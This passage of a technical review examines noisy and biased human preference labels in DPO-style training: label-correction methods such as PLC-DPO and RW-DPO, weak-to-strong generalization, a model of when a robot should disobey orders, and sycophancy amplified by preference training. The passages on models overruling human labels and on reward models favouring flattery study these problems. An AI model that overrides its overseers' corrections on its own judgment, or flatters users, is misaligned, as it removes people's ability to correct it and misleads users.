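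The evidence is mixed on whether people's confidence is calibrated, meaning that people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews several studies that found annotators' confidence usually reliable, but it reports that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves. *LOUC* (2023) studied people who decided whether pairs of items matched, and measured overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy. More confident people tended to be more overconfident, though some of that trend is built into the measure because it includes confidence. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites research in which people showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when giving numerical ranges.

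Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether strong preference ratings between chatbot answers predict which answer another annotator will choose. They took pairs from HelpSteer3 with at least three annotators, hid one annotator's rating, and kept the case only if all the others preferred the same answer.

| Average strength of the other ratings (1 to 3) | Hidden ratings | Hidden annotator agreed |
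|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger ratings went with more agreement, but even weak ones predicted the hidden choice almost perfectly. Gunter's targets treat "slightly better" as a probability of 0.75, which would be far too low here. These agreement rates are so much higher than in other preference data that the released dataset may already leave out many dissenting ratings. Khorasani and colleagues say their test doesn't show that stated strength is calibrated or that the levels are equally spaced. The test also measures agreement, not correctness.

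### Different people, different scales

One annotator may say "much better" about half the pairs and another about one in twenty. Afsharrad and colleagues' model uses the same boundaries for everyone, so it would treat this difference in labeling as a difference between the answers.

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) adjusts for differences in how annotators report confidence. It checks how often others agree with an annotator at each confidence level, then reweights that annotator's confidence accordingly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids a rating scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger.

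*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of preference strength only within the same annotator. Its reward model learns to put a larger gap between two responses' scores when a person called the preference clear than when the same person called it slight. On the MultiPref dataset, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by only 0.6 points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking pairs by how far their four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over the ordinary model and matched its final score with about 30% fewer pairs, though a developer would have to pay four annotators for each pair.

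In this comparison, other people's votes were a better guide to the strength of a preference than the annotator's own statement. Pavlovic and colleagues found something similar with handwritten digits. About six people per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On images where people disagreed, soft labels that counted "unsure" as half a "yes" beat majority labels from the same votes by 0.9 to 3.9 points of accuracy in three small networks. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" did slightly better in two of the three, so discounting for stated doubt had no consistent benefit.

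### How much a few votes can show

A vote share is right on average, but with few voters it can be far off. If 70% of people prefer A and three annotators are chosen at random, all three will prefer A about 34% of the time, exactly two will about 44% of the time, only one will about 19% of the time, and none will about 3% of the time.

| Votes for A | Probability | Target for A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34% | 1 |
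| 2 of 3 | 44% | 0.67 |
| 1 of 3 | 19% | 0.33 |
| 0 of 3 | 3% | 0 |

So about a third of the time, the vote is unanimous even though three people in ten disagree, the case Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned about. In 22% of cases, the target favours the wrong answer. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) gives an example in which four of six reviewers call a text toxic, and describes the resulting 67% as a calibrated label. But with six votes, the true share of people who would call the text toxic could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

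A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each answer. Three votes out of three then give a target of 0.8 and a best margin of 1.39, while thirty out of thirty give a target of 0.97. This works like label smoothing that fades as votes accumulate. But more votes don't remove the effect of random flips, so correcting for them still requires knowing the flip rate.

Even when the share of annotators who prefer an answer is known exactly, it can have several causes. A 60 to 40 split in favor of answer A may mean that the two answers are close, in which case 0.6 is the right target. It may also come from annotators who would prefer A nine times in ten if they read carefully but who guess on three quarters of the pairs. Or 60% of annotators may firmly prefer A and 40% the other answer.

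Stated strength can help separate these cases. Close answers should produce mostly "slightly better" on both sides, and two firm camps should produce "much better" on both sides. Careless annotators are more likely to change their answers when asked again. But the ordinal model doesn't account for two camps. At a score difference of 0, with the boundaries above, it predicts only about 5% of annotators at each extreme. Zhang and colleagues' counts showed that such strongly opposed ratings are not rare. A developer who averages the ratings before training can't detect this disagreement, because three votes of "much better" on each side average to zero, the same as six ties.

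## Letting the trained model decide which labels to doubt

Vote shares and strength ratings both require extra work from annotators. Two methods from 2026 need only one label per pair and use the model being trained to check it. When the model's margin contradicts a label strongly enough, they reduce the label's influence or train towards the other answer. ROPO and Dr. DPO can only reduce the label's influence.

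### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) assume in *PLC-DPO* that every recorded preference is clean (the chosen answer is better), flipped (the rejected answer is better) or tied (there is no good reason to prefer either). Their method estimates which of these applies from the DPO margin h.

It first puts the margin on a standard scale, z = (h − μ) / s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins. With the default settings, each state then gets a score:

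- clean: log π₁ + z / 0.55
- flipped: log π₂ − z / 0.55
- tied: log π₃ − |z| / 1.15

The π values are fixed starting weights. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives three shares that add up to 1. The clean share multiplies the ordinary loss, the flipped share multiplies the loss for the reversed label, and the tied share multiplies log(1 + e^|h|), which is lowest when the margin h is 0.

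This three-part loss never fully replaces ordinary DPO. Its weight is at most 0.85 × [(largest share − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8, which is zero when the three shares are equal. The first 7% of training uses only ordinary DPO, and the correction then strengthens gradually. The table shows the result at full strength, assuming the three starting weights are equal.

| Standardised margin z | Recorded label | Reversed label | Tie |
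|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it can treat a label as probably flipped even when the model ranks the two responses the same way the label does, if the margin is smaller than usual. For example, if the margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0 has a z of −1. PLC-DPO then puts 70% of the weight on the reversed label, although the model ranks neither response above the other.

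The tied state does less than its name suggests. When all the states start with equal weights, it never gets the largest share. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of a dataset with pairs whose two answers had exactly equal scores. For those pairs, a trained model's average share was 0.19 for the flipped state and only 0.09 for the tied state. Removing the tied state lowered the average win rate over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

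The flipped share's ability to find flipped labels depends on which labels are flipped. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels, it averaged 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. When they flipped 5% of labels, choosing only hard pairs, it was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the others, so the method rated the unflipped labels as more doubtful. In the hard-pair test, the flip rate had to reach 30% before the method ranked flipped pairs above the others more than half the time.

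### RW-DPO: a weight for each label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* introduces RW-DPO, which gives every label its own weight w. A weight of 1 means the method fully trusts the label, ½ means the label has no effect, and 0 means the method reverses it. The loss is the likelihood form from the discussion of corrected losses, except that each pair has its own flip rate, 1 − w.

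Without some restraint, the best fit would give weight 0 to every label that the model contradicts at all. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty has two settings, a cut c and a saturation weight w₀, and the weights and the model take turns updating:

1. Divide each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all the margins. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label.
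2. Calculate the current price of doubt, k = (e^c − 1) × (1 − log w / log w₀), or 0 if this is negative.
3. If z is zero or positive, set w to 1. Otherwise let s = σ(z), the probability that the model gives the recorded label on the standard scale, and set w to [k / (1 + k)] × (1 − s) / (1 − 2s), or to 1 if the result is higher.
4. Train the model with the new weights and return to the first step.

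On the first pass, only labels with a z below −c lose weight. The penalty for doubting a label then falls with its weight, which makes it easier to doubt the label further. Once w drops to w₀, the penalty is zero, and the next update reverses the label. Whether a label's weight reaches w₀ depends on the settings. The table shows what happens to a label with z fixed at −3 under two pairs of settings from the paper.

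| Update | c = 1, w₀ = 0.3 | c = 0.85, w₀ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.57 |

The researchers used the second pair of settings for their language model. With those settings, the weight never falls below 0.54, however strongly the model contradicts the label, so RW-DPO reversed no labels in that test. But it nearly ignored the labels it gave the lowest weights. At a margin of −2.20, a label with a weight of 0.57 pulls with a strength of 0.03, compared with 0.90 in ordinary DPO.

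In simulations, RW-DPO was good at detecting obvious flips. The researchers flipped labels only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, where people almost always agree. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, and 91% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. When flips were spread randomly over all pairs, its average error was 0.381, barely below the 0.385 of the likelihood form with a single flip rate for all pairs. Separate weights help little there because many of the flips are on close pairs.

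### How much one label can reveal

The trouble with close pairs is a limit on the data, which no better method could remove. Suppose a developer somehow knows the true margin h for a pair and wants to decide from a single label whether somebody flipped it. The researchers behind RW-DPO prove that, if a flip is as likely as no flip beforehand, even the best possible rule is wrong with probability

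1 / (1 + e^|h|).

The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the less popular answer. The rule fails whenever the annotator's original choice was that answer, so its error rate equals the share of people who sincerely prefer it. That rate is 1% when 99% of people prefer the more popular answer, 10% when 90% do and 40% when 60% do.

Real flip rates are well below one half, which makes auditing close calls harder still. In the running example, 18 of the 26 labels for the worse answer are flips, so doubting one of them is right 69% of the time. With a true preference of 0.6 and the same 20% flip rate, 44 labels favour the worse answer, but only 12 are flips. Reversing all 44 would correct 12 labels and spoil 32. In general, a label that contradicts the true preference is more likely to be a flip than a sincere choice only when that preference is stronger than 1 − ε, which is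 0.8 here.

Finding every flip in a large dataset requires much more one-sided pairs. The paper proves that margins somewhat above log n are enough to find them all among n labels. For 20,000 labels, log n is 9.9, which corresponds to a 0.99995 probability of preferring one answer. Few pairs of chatbot answers are that one-sided. To audit labels on closer pairs, a developer needs more labels on the same pair or other evidence about it.

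The limit also assumes that the developer knows the true margin. During training, only the model's estimate of the margin is available, and the model learned that estimate partly from the labels being doubted.

### A test with known flips

The RW-DPO paper compares its method with PLC-DPO and three older losses, using the benchmark and code from Cho and colleagues. Each method was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels flipped at random. cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. After two passes over the data, a reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs. A win rate of 50% means the model did as well as DPO without added flips.

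| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than making no correction, as the arithmetic of double shrinkage would suggest, and rDPO recovered part of the loss. The two newer methods stayed above 50% throughout. Their differences from each other are within the variation between runs, which reached 2.9 points for RW-DPO at 30% flips.

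This stability appeared only on the second pass. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent fell from 48.8% with no added flips to 31.6% at 30% flips, and PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. DPO started lower and fell less, from 37.8% to 26.4%. Both methods led DPO by about 11 points even with no added flips, and that lead shrank by about half at 30%.

The researchers knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether those were the labels RW-DPO flagged. In the table, a flagged label is one with a weight below 1.

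| Labels flipped | Flips that RW-DPO flagged | Correct labels that it flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO missed more than two thirds of the flipped labels at every flip rate, and at a 10% rate, three quarters of the labels it flagged were correct. It still did better than chance. The share of the removed weight that came from flipped pairs rose from 26% to 43% to 51% as the flip rate increased.

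For PLC-DPO the corresponding figures were 10%, 20% and 30%, the same as if the correction had been spread at random. The comparison is a little unfair to PLC-DPO, because the researchers recorded RW-DPO's weights during training but recomputed PLC-DPO's correction from the final model, which had seen every flipped label twice and might have learned some of them. Going by Cho and colleagues' own averages at 20% flips, 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest, about 38% of the correction fell on flipped pairs.

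Even so, these methods find so few flips that finding them can hardly explain a flat win rate. Accuracy on held-out pairs with unflipped labels supports this doubt. At 30% flips, cDPO had the highest accuracy (66.9%) but the lowest win rate, while RW-DPO had the highest win rate but 61.2% accuracy, down from 65.1% without flips. By this measure, flipped labels did harm RW-DPO, but its win rate did not reflect this. One possible explanation is that ignoring pairs that go against the general pattern lets the model move further towards a style that the judge likes.

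### Rankings that change between papers

Earlier methods also had better results in the papers that introduced them. RE-PO, which infers each annotator's reliability during training, beat DPO by up to 7.0 points in tests by Cao and colleagues. Liang and colleagues reported that ROPO came first in all 18 combinations of two models, three datasets and three rates of flipped labels. Cho and colleagues retrained both, along with other methods, using one fixed recipe per method. The table shows average win rates against DPO when both methods were trained on the same data with no added label flips.

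| Training data | rDPO | RE-PO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 45.4% | 48.0% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 78.9% | 50.4% | 52.7% | 39.0% | 74.3% |
| Nectar | 49.2% | 49.9% | 48.5% | 34.6% | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix | 48.1% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| All 57 comparisons | 55.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 46.7% | 60.5% |

RE-PO scored slightly below DPO, and ROPO came last overall although it nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback. rDPO came second entirely because of its results on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dataset with better preferred answers. PLC-DPO's overall lead comes mostly from UltraFeedback and HH-Golden, since it scored about the same as DPO on the other two datasets.

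Flipping labels changed the ranking of the methods again. On Nectar, ROPO's average against DPO over three benchmarks rose from 25.9% with the original labels to 69.3% with 30% of them flipped. The rise came largely from DPO, which was trained on the same flipped labels and became much worse.

The papers may disagree partly because they use the same name for different methods. Cho and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on separating length from quality in DPO for their rDPO baseline, though elsewhere they cite Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss. The papers also differ in their base models, training data and settings, and RE-PO's results are sensitive to its starting reliability.

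The results also depend on the judge. Cho and colleagues' main tests and the RW-DPO comparison both used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that is itself trained on preferences. Cho and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge some of the same answers. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO fell from 76.9% to 61.3%, and ROPO's from 71.9% to 55.0%. PLC-DPO still ranked above ROPO, but each method's margin above 50% shrank by more than half.

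Skywork also disagrees with 22.9% of the original UltraFeedback labels, and PLC-DPO's flipped share tends to be higher on those pairs. When one of them is compared with a pair whose label Skywork agrees with, the disputed pair has the higher share 78% of the time. Cho and colleagues take this as independent support for the corrections. But it also means that PLC-DPO tends to overrule the labels that Skywork, its judge, would overrule, which would raise its win rate whether or not those labels were wrong. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, so a method's success there is weak evidence of when it should overrule people.

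### When the model knows better

The case for overruling labels is strongest when the model is more capable than whoever supplied them. In the December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong language model on labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reached with correct labels was closed by training on the weak model's labels.

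Ordinary training already closed part of the gap, since the strong model didn't copy all of its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues then added a term that rewards the model for confidence in its own answer:

(1 − α) × loss on the weak label + α × loss on the model's own answer.

When the weak label and the model's own answer agree, this is ordinary training. When they disagree, the target gives the weak label a probability of 1 − α and the model's answer a probability of α. With α at 0.75, these are 0.25 and 0.75, so the model is trained to keep its answer but with less confidence. When the performance gap between teacher and student was widest, this method typically recovered nearly 80% of it on language tasks, up from about a quarter. Results were much weaker for preferences, where reward models trained on weak labels in the ordinary way typically closed only about a tenth of the gap.

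Later theory explains when such disagreement helps. In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting with squared errors, that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that the student can learn the correct function, as well as any blend of the functions it can learn. Without these assumptions, a student can disagree with its teacher and be wrong.

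By 2026, models had become more accurate than human answer keys in some fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

An audit of older physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), found the same thing on a larger scale. The grader rejected 98 of the model's answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Training that treated those answer keys as ground truth would have penalized the model about ten times as often for being right as for being wrong.

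A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability a, the label is wrong with probability ε, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right with probability

aε / [aε + (1 − a)(1 − ε)].

When the model and a label disagree, the model is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate than the labels. A model that is right 98% of the time is right in 92% of its disagreements with labels that have a 20% error rate. The small language model in the RW-DPO test agreed with about 65% of unflipped held-out labels. At that accuracy, it would be right in 17, 32 and 44% of its disagreements with labels that have flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%. RW-DPO flagged only the labels with which the model disagreed more strongly and did a little better, with 24, 40 and 50% of its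 flags correct.

Experts can check the answer to a physics problem when a model disputes its label, but many preference labels have no answer that experts can check. If annotators are there to report whether they find a reply patronising, being better at physics doesn't qualify a model to correct them. If the annotators have the authority to decide a question, in Coyne's sense, a confident prediction that they decided wrongly is no reason to change their vote.

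### When the labels are meant to change the model

Developers often collect preference labels to correct a model's bad behavior. In those cases, the labels that contradict the model are the useful ones, and a method that treats them as probably wrong helps preserve the behavior.

DPO offers some protection because every margin starts at 0, so no label looks wrong at first, whatever the model's habits. The confidence term in weak-to-strong training lacks this protection because it uses the model's own answers, so old habits affect training directly. For PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, the danger depends on what the model learns first.

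Suppose an assistant tends to agree with users' false beliefs. To a dataset of 19,000 pairs in which annotators mostly prefer warm, agreeable replies, a developer adds 1,000 in which they prefer a polite correction. In the language-model test, RW-DPO began with 43 updates of plain DPO on 64 pairs each, about 2,750 in total. With this dataset, only about 140 of those pairs would favour a correction. If the model first learns that agreeable replies are preferred, its margins on the other corrective pairs turn negative, and their labels begin to look like mistakes.

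RW-DPO at its cautious settings would then come close to ignoring those labels. PLC-DPO could do worse and train the model towards the reply that flatters the user. Each such update lowers the margin further, so the label that would have corrected the model looks even more suspicious the next time.

RW-DPO allows an extreme form of this. Reversing all of a model's preferences and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the probability of every recorded label unchanged. A model that treats the labels as correct therefore fits the data no better than its reverse, which treats them all as wrong. Only the penalty and the starting point favour the first. The paper's guarantees assume that the initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. The paper also gives a case where a minority of flipped labels, concentrated on certain pairs, pulls DPO towards the wrong preferences, and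 RW-DPO then stays near them.

Cho and colleagues tested for self-confirmation and found little sign of it. The first 20% of training accounted for only 1.9% of PLC-DPO's total correction, so the model's early estimates had little direct effect. Extending plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well the model recognised flipped labels and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. In another test, removing the gradual start and the confidence limit cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly below plain DPO. But for the main check, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random. Random flips weaken what a model learns without pushing it in a wrong direction, so this check can't show what happens when the model's early estimates are wrong. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

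### Obedience and inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same choice for a robot that takes orders from a person. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot doesn't know what the person wants. It can follow each order literally, or it can infer the person's preferences from the orders so far and do what best satisfies them.

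In Milli and colleagues' model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The person is more likely to order a better action but doesn't always order the best one, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average by acting on its inference than by obeying, because the latest order is part of its evidence and it can still choose to obey. The ideal robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains from using its own judgment, but the longer it takes to learn.

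This result depends on having the right model of the person, but some errors in that model matter more than others. If the robot finds the preferences that best fit the person's orders, a wrong guess about how often the person errs changes only the scale of the inferred weights, so the robot still picks the same actions. Similarly, a wrong estimate of how often labels are flipped changes the strength of a learned preference much more than its direction.

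Missing features do much more harm than irrelevant extra ones. If the person cares about something the robot can't represent, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that follows every order. With irrelevant extra features, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that follows every order. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards richer models and towards obedience.

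A language model can miss a feature in the same way. Suppose annotators check the references in each answer and reject any answer with an invented reference. A model that can't distinguish real references from invented ones rates both answers in a pair as plausible and perhaps scores the longer one higher. The annotators' labels then look like random errors, and changing them to match the model's predictions removes the only information in the data about which references are real.

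Assuming the wrong kind of human error can also ruin the inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared people who err at random with people who err in regular ways, such as giving too little weight to the future. A robot that wrongly assumed random errors sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. But when the robot knew what kind of error to expect, it could learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, because irrational behaviour varied more with what the person wanted. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO use no information about why an annotator might be wrong, only how far the label departs from the model's margin.

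Milli and colleagues propose a test that a robot can run before it starts to disobey. For an initial period, the robot follows every order and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. They nearly always should if the robot's set of features is adequate. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing a relevant feature and should keep obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

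The plain DPO phase in PLC-DPO and RW-DPO resembles the period of obedience, but it ends on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the model has learned. A developer could instead require the model to pass a test in each subject before it may overrule labels there. On medical questions, for example, it would have to be more accurate than the ordinary annotators on a set of questions whose labels several experts had checked. On subjects where it failed, training would keep using the labels as recorded.

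## Errors that many annotators share

Such a test is only as reliable as the experts' labels, and experts can make the same mistakes as everyone else. Most of the methods described so far treat errors as random, so that they average out over many labels. Systematic errors don't average out, because they depend on the content of the answers or the annotator's situation and so push many labels in the same direction.

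### A shared taste for length

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives the time in a sentence, and the other gives the same time after three paragraphs about eggs. People who read both carefully prefer the shorter answer by 0.5 in log-odds, so 62% of them choose it. But most annotators skim and take length as a sign of effort, which adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the longer answer. The longer answer then leads by 0.5 and gets 62% of the labels.

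The table shows what each method learns from many such labels, and the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one at β = 0.5.

| Training | Learned log-odds for the longer answer | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on unbiased labels | −0.50 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 1.73 | 32 |

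cDPO learns a weaker version of the wrong preference, but only because it weakens every preference, right or wrong. rDPO makes the mistake worse, because it corrects the observed 62% to 70%.

PLC-DPO makes it even worse, because the 38% of labels that favour the shorter answer contradict the model and so look like flips. If every pair in the dataset were like this one and the three states started with equal weights, the method at full strength would put 78% of each of those labels' weight on the reversed label. RW-DPO also looks for errors among these labels.

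Reliability models give low ratings to annotators who consistently disagree with the majority, even when those annotators are right. If one annotator in ten reads carefully and the scores follow the nine who skim, Crowd-BT would give the careful annotator a reliability of 0 on pairs like this one. A more varied workload reduces the penalty. If half the pairs had answers of equal length and a preference of 0.9 that everyone shared, the careful annotator's estimated reliability would be 0.96, still below the 1 that the skimmers get.

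No flip rate describes this error. On the egg question, the longer answer's true share is 38% and its observed share is 62%, so the flip rate would have to be 100%. On a question where the longer answer really is better by 0.5, the same bias raises its lead to 1.5 and its share from 62% to 82%. That moves the share further from one half, but random flips at a rate below one half can only move it closer, so the formula gives an impossible flip rate of −80%.

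More data doesn't help either. With 10,000 labels, the developer would know the 62% figure to within about one percentage point but would still have no sign that anything was wrong.

### Tests with patterned errors

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* includes a simulation in which label flips were tied to an irrelevant feature. The flip rate mattered far more in this simulation than the choice of method. The table shows the angle, in radians, between the estimated and true preference weights, which was 0.153 with correct labels.

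| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.277 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.242 |
| 20% | 0.424 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.376 |
| 30% | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.625 |
| 40% | 1.016 | 1.016 | 1.027 | 1.022 |

If comparisons were spread evenly in every direction, about 5% of pairs would be in the wrong order at an angle of 0.153, and 32% at an angle of 1.02. RW-DPO was slightly better than the others at low flip rates, but all of them failed at a 40% flip rate. The corrections also benefited from settings tuned on clean labels, which a developer whose annotators share a bias wouldn't have.

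When the features followed a symmetric bell curve instead of a lopsided one, the patterned flips did no more harm to the direction than random flips. The simulated annotators made more mistakes when the irrelevant feature was high, but they didn't favour that feature, so with symmetric features their mistakes balanced out. A preference for length wouldn't balance out, because it always favours the same side.

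Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared random and systematic errors in ratings in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They had a language model play 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, and score answers from 0 to 10. They then trained a small model to predict those scores from the verdicts of ten AI judges. With clean ratings, the small model explained about 58% of the variation in scores. When they added random errors of up to 3 points to 30% of the ratings, it still explained more than half. It did worse when they shifted ratings up or down by as much as 2 points, or squeezed the scale into the range from 2 to 8. Either change lowered the figure to below 40% once it affected half the ratings.

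This is weak evidence about preference labels, because the raters were simulated and a rater who squeezes scores into a narrower range still ranks every pair of answers in the same order. Much of the measured damage may therefore be to the size of the scores, which a choice between two answers doesn't record.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A bias far smaller than the one in the egg example can still change a model's behaviour. The ideal model weights each answer by exp(r / β), so a bias that raises one answer's reward by Δ relative to another's multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by exp(Δ / β).

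Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to annotators' working conditions. They suggest that people under sustained strain, for instance after long exposure to distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose annotators give 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53 to 47, which gives the validating answer a reward lead of 0.12.

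| β | Odds of the validating answer multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 11 |

Like other shared errors, this bias wouldn't show up in a check of whether annotators agree. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, their labels give about as much information as those of 48 independent people. This makes measurements of the shift less precise but doesn't change its size.

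Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer an argument and a plan for testing it, but no data on annotators. The strain of exposure to distressing content is well documented, but mostly among content moderators, and nobody has measured whether it changes preference labels. One of their predictions is that an annotator's preference for validation should grow with this exposure, but only a company with its own annotation records could check that.

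### Agreement with mistaken users

Sycophancy, or telling users they are right when they aren't, is better documented and often increases during preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the labels to the finished model.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before preference training, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. A model trained optimally against that reward then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the original model is so confident in the facts that it almost never agrees. That holds only if β is not too small, since a model that agreed once in a thousand times would still reach 13% at β = 0.1.

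The average score doesn't always determine whether training makes agreement more or less common. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are flattering enough to score 2. Corrections have the higher average, and training at β = 2 makes agreement rarer. But at β = 0.5, the few flattering answers gain so much probability that agreement becomes more common.

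Under weak optimisation, the reward depends on the average log-odds over comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers, so knowing which answer most annotators prefer is also not enough. Suppose annotators compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, the average becomes +0.08, because flips weaken the one strong preference far more than the nine mild ones. Random errors can therefore tip a reward towards flattery even though they favour neither answer. In this case, rDPO with the right flip rate would correct the shift.

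Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

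They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the amplification account, but it doesn't show that biased labels caused the reward gap. A reward model might also favour agreement because it can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

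In a 2024 study summarised by Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. One possible reason is that annotators find agreement more polite and supportive. Another is that they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues propose this as a conjecture that developers could test by having somebody else label the answers.

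### Errors that reviewers miss

Annotators can also share a blind spot without favouring any particular style. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They write about AI systems that do safety research, but the reasoning applies to any work that people find hard to check.

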